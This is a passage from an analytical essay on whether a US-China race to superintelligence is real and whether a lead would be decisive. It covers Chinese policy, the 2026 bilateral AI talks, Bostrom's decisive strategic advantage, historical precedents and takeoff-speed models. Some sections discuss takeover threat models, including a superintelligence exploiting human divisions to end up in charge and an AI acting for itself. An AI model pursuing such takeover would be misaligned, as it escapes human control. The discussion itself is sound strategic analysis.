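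Premise 2 depends less on total spending than on what the money is spent on. A government could spend $56 billion a year on AI for factories and hospitals without racing to AGI, but a much smaller sum would be alarming if it gave one laboratory most of the country's best chips and researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

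Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the general case in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay that circulated in 2025 and appeared in a book the next year. Its central claim, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, is that neither China's "public rhetoric, nor publicly available evidence relating to investment or concentration of relevant resources" supports the view that the country is pursuing a race to AGI. He does not argue that China is uninterested in AI or harmless, and in the article with Loke he accepts that competition and rivalry with the United States are inevitable for now. He thinks the story of a race is itself dangerous because it breeds mistrust and makes cooperation harder.

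His conclusion fits the policies and spending described above, and it held up reasonably well over the following year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still found that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

That qualification leaves room for a secret programme. The harder such a programme would be to hide, the more reassuring the lack of public evidence is. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A Chinese effort as large as the American bomb project would need large data centres, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, some of whom would presumably stop publishing. So far the leading Chinese companies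 have kept publishing. A small team working inside a company's existing data centre would be easier to hide, but it would have no more chips than the company already had, so it would struggle to overtake the Americans unless it stole their work.

China's aims could also change, which is more troubling. In 2025 many Chinese advisers were relaxed about AGI because they did not expect it soon. If that was the main reason for the government's restraint, further progress in AI could end that restraint, and the forecasts described earlier have become more dramatic since then. The Party has a lot of power over Chinese companies and could probably move their researchers and data centres into one project within months. American racing might persuade it to do so. It could not produce advanced chips as quickly, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He has an interest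 in saying so because he is defending his government's export policy. But if he is roughly right, a Chinese decision to race would take time to produce results, and intelligence agencies would have a chance to notice it.

Chinese companies might also race without the state. Premise 2 does not strictly need a government programme, and a company in China that built superintelligence would have trouble keeping it from the Party. The companies' capabilities would then matter more than what the leadership wants today. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, only the embargo on advanced chips. A state-led race could ease that shortage by pooling chips that companies otherwise have to compete for.

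This version of the premise supports export controls better than faster AI development in the United States. Limits on chips hold Chinese companies back whatever their government intends. The argument against American safety rules depends on a Chinese developer being close behind and able to use a short delay to get ahead. A company's statement that it hopes to build superintelligence one day does not show that it is in that position.

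### Talking to Washington

While American politicians were describing a race, the two governments began to talk about AI again. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026). The previous official talks were in May 2024 (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

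US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, chaired the round. At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

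The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said its purpose was to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). China's own statement didn't use the term. Trump's officials now use "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI of any kind, so the White House statement is no evidence that Xi is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense.

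The talks are weak evidence about whether China is racing, because a government can discuss risks while trying to win, and the United States was doing something close to that. A commitment that would put a racing country at a disadvantage would be more convincing. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested one such commitment, to report AI incidents. Citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it described plans to discuss which incidents each country must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what should happen if it fails to. A country that reported every serious loss of control would reveal a good deal about its most advanced models. The plans also covered a common scale for grading AI risks and a greater say for other countries.

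The September agreement did not go that far. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text even defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. It also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent expected that in November the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

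Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a limit on how capable either country's AI may become. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

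The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange between officials that both governments had promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the exchange. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still listed it as planned for that month.

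## What would make a lead decisive

If China did start racing, the United States would have to judge how much it mattered to build superintelligence first. American politicians often call a lead in AI "decisive" without explaining what it would decide. They could mean a war over Taiwan, the world market for AI, or who governs the planet, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.

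### Enough to rule the world

In the strictest sense, a lead is decisive if it gives a country what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the "domination" of premise 4. He introduced the term in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, quotes his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Because the definition includes other advantages, a country might meet it by combining slightly better AI with a larger army or more factories.

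How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Russia, for example, could destroy most American cities tomorrow but could not rule the United States.

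For an American lead to be decisive in Bostrom's sense, a single actor would also have to direct the AI towards a common purpose and keep it away from rivals. Grace notes that AI could outperform all of humanity put together and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies of it. If several American companies each sold superintelligence to customers around the world, the United States could be far ahead technically and still be unable to dominate anyone.

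A decisive lead could produce a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow. Even a moral code might count if everyone adopted it and enforced it on everyone else. A singleton could therefore form by agreement, without anyone first gaining the power to conquer the world.

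Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state that used a decisive advantage could replace this system with hierarchy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* puts it.

### Having the power and using it

A country could have a decisive strategic advantage and never create a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. Few states would risk losing all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Some leaders have moral limits on what they will do. Others might fear the unknown, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them.

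Conspirators also have to worry about one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty can seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has some reason to respect the existing rules. The last reason is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have been appalling even for the only country with nuclear weapons.

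Bostrom thinks most of these restraints would be weaker for an AI acting for itself, which might have no internal factions and no aversion to large risks. They would still apply to a government in control of its AI, though better technology would make cost less of a restraint. A country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted to do so.

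A decisive advantage need not last, so having one doesn't by itself mean that the loser can never catch up. If the leader could have taken over the world during a six-month lead but chose not to, it had a decisive advantage for six months and then lost it. Amadori and colleagues describe a further step in the dominance doctrine, in which AI eventually lets the leader hold or increase its lead indefinitely. Without that step, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader stops its rivals' AI programmes. The rival's government can't safely assume that the leader will be restrained, so it has reason to fear the leader's power whether or not the leader intends to use it.

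### Lesser advantages

People also use "decisive" for advantages that fall well short of this. The weakest is a first-mover advantage, which is any benefit of arriving first. A company with the first superhuman programmer might gain a year of high profits before its competitors had one too. It would also have to choose between selling its invention and keeping it, and selling is usually better. Grace thinks a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to gain power, even though writing could have looked like a way to speed up every later invention.

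Setting standards, which is what David Sacks meant by winning, gives a country more leverage. If the world runs on American chips and software, Washington can threaten to cut a country off. In 2019, American restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps and services for new phones made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's sales abroad collapsed, but the company wrote its own operating system and survived. Dependence on a standard is a serious weakness, but a large country can escape it with time and money.

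Economic predominance is stronger still, because a richer country can buy more of everything, including weapons. At the end of the Second World War, the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. This wealth paid for the rebuilding of Western Europe and a worldwide network of bases. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or the Communists from winning the civil war in China.

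Military superiority in one theatre can settle a particular war. In 1991 an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft and precision bombs drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. If AI gave China the same kind of superiority around Taiwan, it might take the island but still be unable to dictate to Washington.

A government could reasonably spend a great deal to avoid losing any of these contests. But the loser of each one keeps its government, its laboratories and any nuclear weapons it has, and can try again. The claim that a country has only one chance to win requires a lead much closer to Bostrom's definition.

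### A threshold or a gap

People who take a decisive lead to mean world domination can have two different kinds of lead in mind. Some seem to imagine that once AI reaches a certain level, it defeats every rival below that level. Others think domination requires a large gap between the two sides, whatever level the leader has reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the difference with numbered capability levels, where present AI is CL-1, the next level is CL-2, and so on. On the threshold reading, some level CL-N gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival one step behind at CL-(N-1). On the gap reading, no single step is enough, and a leader might need CL-30 against a rival at CL-15.

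An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a decisive lead requires reaching a threshold level or a certain gap over the rival. Suppose developers gain one level every two months and the rival is six months, or three levels, behind. Suppose also that the threshold would be CL-20 and the necessary gap would be fifteen levels.

| Leader | Rival | If CL-20 is the threshold | If a gap of 15 levels is needed |
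|---|---|---|---|
| CL-19 | CL-16 | Leader can't dominate yet | Leader can't dominate |
| CL-20 | CL-17 | Leader can dominate | Leader can't dominate |
| CL-23 | CL-20 | Rival is over the threshold too | Leader can't dominate |

On the threshold reading, the leader has a decisive advantage for six months, until the rival crosses the threshold too. The leader then loses its chance unless it has already acted. On the gap reading, a six-month lead is never decisive at this speed of progress, because the leader has to be fifteen levels ahead. That would take a thirty-month lead, or progress five times as fast.

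Believers in a decisive lead care so much about the speed of an intelligence explosion because faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger gap in capability. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months might be enough depends on very fast progress and fails if progress is slower. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes another way for a gap to become decisive. A side with a sufficiently large lead first interferes with its rival's AI development, then builds up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. At the start, the leader would only need to be able to hold its rival back, not dominate it, though a rival that feared this could try to sabotage the leader too.

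Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study how technology affects international politics and argue that an army's strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Better AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make a million of them, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A country slightly behind in AI but ahead in manufacturing might have the stronger army.

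The best case for a threshold comes from tasks where nearly succeeding is as bad as failing. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of a rival's nuclear missiles would leave enough to destroy the attacker's cities, so the attacker's position would change suddenly once it could destroy all of them. Even then, the threshold would rise if the rival hid its missiles better or built more of them, which it might do quite well even with slightly weaker AI.

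Nobody can currently work out where such a threshold would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likens people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who is sure that it couldn't, and equally to anyone who is sure that it could or that a particular model in 2027 would do it.

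### The Spanish conquests

A country may be able to dominate the world without having most of its resources. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Paul Christiano argued that a small group normally can't stay ahead because everyone else combined does more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A large country would need a far smaller gain. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple its productivity to match all other countries combined, if their output stayed the same.

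Other people doubt that a conqueror has to match the rest of the world. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which a few hundred Europeans overcame much larger opponents within a few years. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's history textbook page *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Within about two years he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than two hundred men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of about forty thousand nearby. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him in 1533.

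Historians attribute the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires to several causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* mentions the conquerors' audacity, their firepower and horses, and the divisions within both empires, which won the Spanish local allies. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* adds smallpox, which killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and badly weakened its army.

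The war in Mexico helps to separate these causes. In June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards, who lost hundreds of men as they fled the city. The Spaniards already had steel, horses and guns, so this technology was not enough by itself. Cortés besieged the city the following year and won. By then he had more Spaniards, but he also had tens of thousands of native allies, mainly from the rival state of Tlaxcala, and an epidemic had struck the defenders.

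Kokotajlo, commenting under Grace's post, accepts that local rebels helped the Spaniards and replies that they would help an AI as well. A superintelligence might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge of the winner. A country with superintelligence could likewise look for allies among its rival's neighbours and discontented citizens. Many of the peoples who joined Cortés wanted to be rid of the Aztecs and then found themselves under Spanish rule. His success therefore shows that a small force can dominate a large one by exploiting its divisions. Disease also doesn't explain every case, because it played little part in Kokotajlo's third, in which Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. But capturing ports is a much smaller achievement than ruling an empire.

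The conquests are much weaker evidence that a short lead would be decisive. The Aztecs had no iron weapons, horses or guns, and knew nothing about the people who had them. In the previous section's terms, they were closer to CL-15 facing CL-30 than to a rival one level behind. They had two years to learn, whereas American and Chinese developers study one another's models constantly. Spain never came close to dominating rivals with roughly the same weapons, such as France and England.

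### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage in those years. The bomb also fits the threshold reading better than most technologies do, because a country either has one or doesn't.

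The United States used its nuclear monopoly once, against Japan, which was already close to defeat. It never used the monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, in large part because it had very few bombs. According to declassified American government figures, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and about 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

Delivering the bombs would have been difficult too. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that as late as 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry atomic bombs, all from one unit in New Mexico. The bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds each, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin that year, Washington sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but those planes had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs.

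In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that attacking seventy Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and kept fighting. The United States could have destroyed Soviet cities without gaining the power to rule the country.

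Restraint also played a part. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, argued for threatening or launching a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. President Truman refused to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon and kept the stockpile under civilian control. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has called this pattern "self-deterrence". Its causes were practical as well as moral, and included the fears of allies and a lack of suitable targets. American leaders never had the option of an easy and certain victory, so it is hard to know how much restraint they would have shown if the military prospects had been better.

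The United States tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into something like a singleton by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology everywhere. No great power could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that the Americans and their allies could outvote him, and refused. David Holloway, in his history of the Soviet bomb, argues that Stalin feared intimidation more than an imminent attack, and that the threat of the bomb made him less willing to give way in negotiations, or at least less willing to be seen doing so.

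In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month, partly thanks to designs that spies had stolen. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the explosion. Some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly was over and needed more evidence. A rival's progress in AI would probably leave no such trace, so a leader might be even less sure how far ahead it was.

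The US atomic monopoly shows that the first country to acquire a powerful new technology can still lack enough weapons, the means to deliver them or the will to dominate. It is a weaker guide to a technology that removes those obstacles. An atomic bomb could not design a better bomb or run the factory that made it, and each one needed scarce plutonium or uranium. A developer can copy software as fast as its chips allow, so a leader might have thousands of AI systems capable of cyberattacks within hours of building the first. Missiles and drones would still take time to manufacture, though superintelligence might speed this up.

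### Electricity and cars

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that AI will probably resemble electricity, cars and computers more than the bomb. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and all developed countries now have it. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, but Toyota later became just as important as their companies. Computing's pioneers worked in several countries, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

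Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber rather than the atomic bomb, because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI instead of none. When the United States invented stealth, its enemies had planes that were a little worse and a little easier to see, but when it invented the bomb, they had no weaker version that could destroy half a city. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* also compares AI with stealth but reaches the opposite conclusion.

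Alexander's examples are good evidence that a pioneer of a widely useful technology rarely keeps it to itself, but weaker evidence that a lead never matters, because he counts only the countries that caught up. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries with steamships, railways and machine guns conquered most of Africa, and Britain's industrial head start had already helped it build the largest empire in history. This fits the gap reading, since a wide gap in technology led to domination while a narrow gap between industrial powers did not. The size of a two-year gap also depends on how fast AI improves, and GPT-4 was the newest model Alexander could name when he wrote.

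None of his examples, such as electric light, could improve itself either. He grants that a sudden intelligence explosion would be an exception, in which a country with a six-month lead might gain fusion power and starships overnight. He is sceptical that this will happen while compute limits progress, and he thinks a developer that did reach this point would have no time to correct its AI before it became uncontrollable. He criticises people who call AI an ordinary technology when asked to make it safe but also say that losing the race would be a catastrophe, which is true only if AI isn't ordinary.

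This is a strong objection to the campaigns against safety rules described earlier. It doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to be extraordinary and worries about controlling it.

Alexander goes further and doubts that it would matter much who won, as long as the AI stayed under control. He thinks a ruler with that much wealth and security would have little reason to oppress anyone. He argues that Xi put Uighurs in camps out of fear of revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He admits that this assumes a ruler who is not actively cruel, and he counts Xi, Mark Zuckerberg and Joe Biden as decent enough. Bostrom gives a reason to want more assurance than that. Today the people of a badly governed country can emigrate, copy their neighbours' institutions or hope that a better-run rival overtakes it, but under a bad singleton they would have none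 of these options.

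## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as AI speeds up

Bostrom thinks the first builder could pull away from everyone else, mainly because of how the length of the "takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compares with the usual gap between a leading project and its nearest rival. In *Superintelligence* he looked at past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, and found typical gaps of a few months to a few years.

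If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could go either way, and *AI 2027* describes one in this middle range. In a 2014 comment on Grace's post, Christiano agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised people. If AI research became the most valuable thing in the world overnight, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might own 90% of what mattered. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

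### Months ahead and times ahead

If AI progress speeds up, a follower can stay six months behind the leader while the gap in capability between their AIs becomes very large. If the follower repeats the leader's progress L months later, and capability doubles every T months, the leader's AI is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 24-month lead |
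|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

The formula assumes that the two sides have equal resources and that nothing spills over between them. A leader with more chips could also lengthen its lead as measured in time, while the follower could shorten it by copying the leader. The formula also assumes that the doubling never stops, so nobody should take the 17 million literally.

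Progress would probably speed up for the leader first. Suppose capability doubles once a year in both countries until their AI can take over research, and once a month after that. A leader six months ahead starts out 1.4 times as capable. When the follower's AI can take over research, six months after the leader's, the leader's capability has doubled six more times and is 64 times the follower's. The ratio stays there while both double every month. If the leader then reaches a ceiling that applies to everyone, the follower catches up six months later. Under these assumptions, the time lead never grows beyond six months, and the capability lead is large only temporarily.

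It is also hard to say what "64 times as capable" would mean in a conflict between countries, because nobody has a scale that converts capability into odds of winning. Chess has such a scale, and Toby Ord (2026) uses the game in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to show how much depends on the way progress is measured. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The same steady improvement is therefore a straight line in Elo points and an exponential curve in strength. A program with 1.4 times its opponent's strength would win about 59% of the games that aren't drawn, and one with 64 times the strength about 98%.

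### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might gain the power to take over the world even if the takeoff was fairly gradual. He started from a forecast he had heard from Christiano, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He first claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. A single warship of a new type could often defeat whole fleets of the type it replaced. A fighter pilot facing planes thirty years older could keep shooting them down until he ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take only 0.3 to 3 years, and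 technology companies often have leads of that size.

The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself for that long. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spying and leaking would still depend on people in ordinary institutions and would not become 10 to 100 times faster. Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. The leader would not have to sell its discoveries either, since investors and parent companies often support AI developers for years without a profit. He saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over, whether or not it did.

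His main scenario contains an arithmetic error. The leader starts a year ahead, and its lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress became at least 60 times faster.

He also has to explain why no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution itself. Britain was ahead, and Parliament tried to protect its lead by forbidding skilled craftsmen to emigrate and merchants to export many kinds of machinery. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned to run Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, left for America anyway, and the next year he had similar machines working in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted its bans on emigration in 1824 and on exporting machinery in 1843. By 1900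 the United States was making more manufactured goods than Britain, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project. That is probably right about discoveries, though a thief can copy a finished AI model much faster than Slater could rebuild a mill. But leaks are only part of the explanation. Output per person in Britain grew by less than 1% a year in the early decades of industrialisation. Even at 1%, it would take seventy years to double, and a thirty-year lead would make a country only about 1.35 times as productive. Britain's lead was much bigger in cotton and a few other industries, but its long head start gave it only a modest lead in capability across the whole economy. Kokotajlo's conjecture fits weapons better, which changed faster.

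### Two cars and a tailwind

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published a *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage") and retracted a key step in his earlier argument. He had confused how many private ideas the leader has with how long the follower needs to catch up. Many readers had attacked the claim that a leader could keep its lead for several years, but he thought none of them had noticed this mistake.

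He compares two developers who share nothing to two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and everyone can use the other 90%, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but both cars are soon going so fast that the second covers it in much less than three seconds.

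A made-up example illustrates how large the effect can be. The leader has three units of ideas that the follower lacks, and progress runs at one unit a year, so the lead is three years. Progress then rises to ten units a year, nine of them public and one private to the leader. A year later the leader is four units ahead, so its capability lead has grown by a third. But the follower now gains at least nine units a year from public ideas alone, so it can cover those four units in about 0.4 years, much less than the original three.

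The result depends heavily on what share of new progress the leader keeps to itself. The table below varies that share and assumes the follower discovers nothing of its own.

| Share of progress private to the leader | Capability lead after a year | Time lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 units | 0.4 years |
| 30% | 6 units | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 8 units | 1.6 years |
| 70% | 10 units | 3.3 years |

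To keep a three-year lead in this example, the leader has to make about two-thirds of all progress itself and share none of it. The follower's own discoveries would make that even harder. Kokotajlo concluded in his review that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching it to thirty years during the twentieth century. Even so, he thought that a company responsible for 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably get a decisive advantage.

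That may be consistent, because it is unclear which kind of lead decides the outcome. A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said there was probably a better model than his. The same speed-up can make domination more or less likely, depending on the reading. On the gap reading from the previous section, the leader in the 10% case is slightly closer to domination after a year, but on the threshold reading it has lost most of its head start and has only about five months to act.

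The model was about companies, so it needs some adjustment for countries. An idea that spreads from OpenAI to Google is public within the United States, but it helps China only if it spreads there too. A country can therefore keep a larger share of progress private than any one company can. Christiano accepted this part of the argument. He doubted that a company could pull ahead and later win a war easily, but he thought a major power plausibly could, and that this would take less time as technological progress sped up.

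Keeping ideas private also costs money. A developer that sells nothing has less to spend on chips than a competitor that sells its best models, so it may fall behind. Kokotajlo's review counts this among the forces that shorten a lead. He weighs it against the leader's ability to attract talent and investment, gather data from more users, and lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

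How much a leader can keep to itself depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, described three kinds in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms and training methods and runs them on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build more chip factories and everything those factories need.

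A software explosion favours the leader most. It needs no new factories, so it could take place inside one company, with few outsiders knowing. Davidson and his co-authors expected it to concentrate power in one company or country by default. If it started soon, that country would most likely be the United States. However, software is the easiest part of AI to steal.

Better chips would take longer to develop and involve more countries. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Improving the first and largest stage of a model's training takes months, and improving the software that connects a finished model to its tools can take seconds. American companies design the leading AI chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. The United States would therefore share the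 advantage with its allies and need their cooperation to keep it.

Davidson and his co-authors say a full-stack explosion would spread across many industries and countries. China's factories, power plants and construction companies would then matter a great deal, as Amodei feared. If software progress stalled early and production became the bottleneck, a country that had been a year behind in algorithms might overtake the leader.

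### When software progress sustains itself

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Ord sets out the model economists use to weigh these two effects. In this model, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research AI can do on a given number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress if some of them duplicate one another's work. The model uses λ for how strongly progress responds to extra researchers and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

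With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up on its own if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 81% as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes about 23% longer. A fairly small difference between λ and β can thus determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured either value well.

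Taken literally, the first case means that if the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. Economists know that something would interrupt this, but Ord thinks their equations hide the probable cause. Developers or their AI need time to design, train and test each new system, and he calls this the generation time. If it can never fall below a week, only about 52 rounds of improvement fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. He proves that in his model, however large each improvement is, growth becomes infinite within a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough.

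This rules out very little in practice, since growth can still be faster than any exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI took over from human researchers, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. The leader's advantage would be greatest when its AI worked at machine speed while the follower still depended on people. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

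If every developer's progress levels off at the same ceiling, the follower catches up. But Ord also lists ceilings that depend on a developer's hardware, training data or starting system, so a leader with more chips might level off higher than its rival and stay ahead permanently.

The size of the speed-up matters more for the US-China race than whether progress would ever become infinitely fast. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years in one was possible. If capability had been doubling every year, a six-month lead would have made the leader 1.4 times as capable. At triple speed, the same lead would make it 2.8 times as capable, and at ten times the speed, 32 times. Ord considers even a tenfold speed-up dangerous,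 because society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Ideas usually become harder to find. In 2014, chipmakers needed about eighteen times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as they did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts tends to slow to the speed of its slowest part, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. Thorstad also argues that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources people put into it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly.

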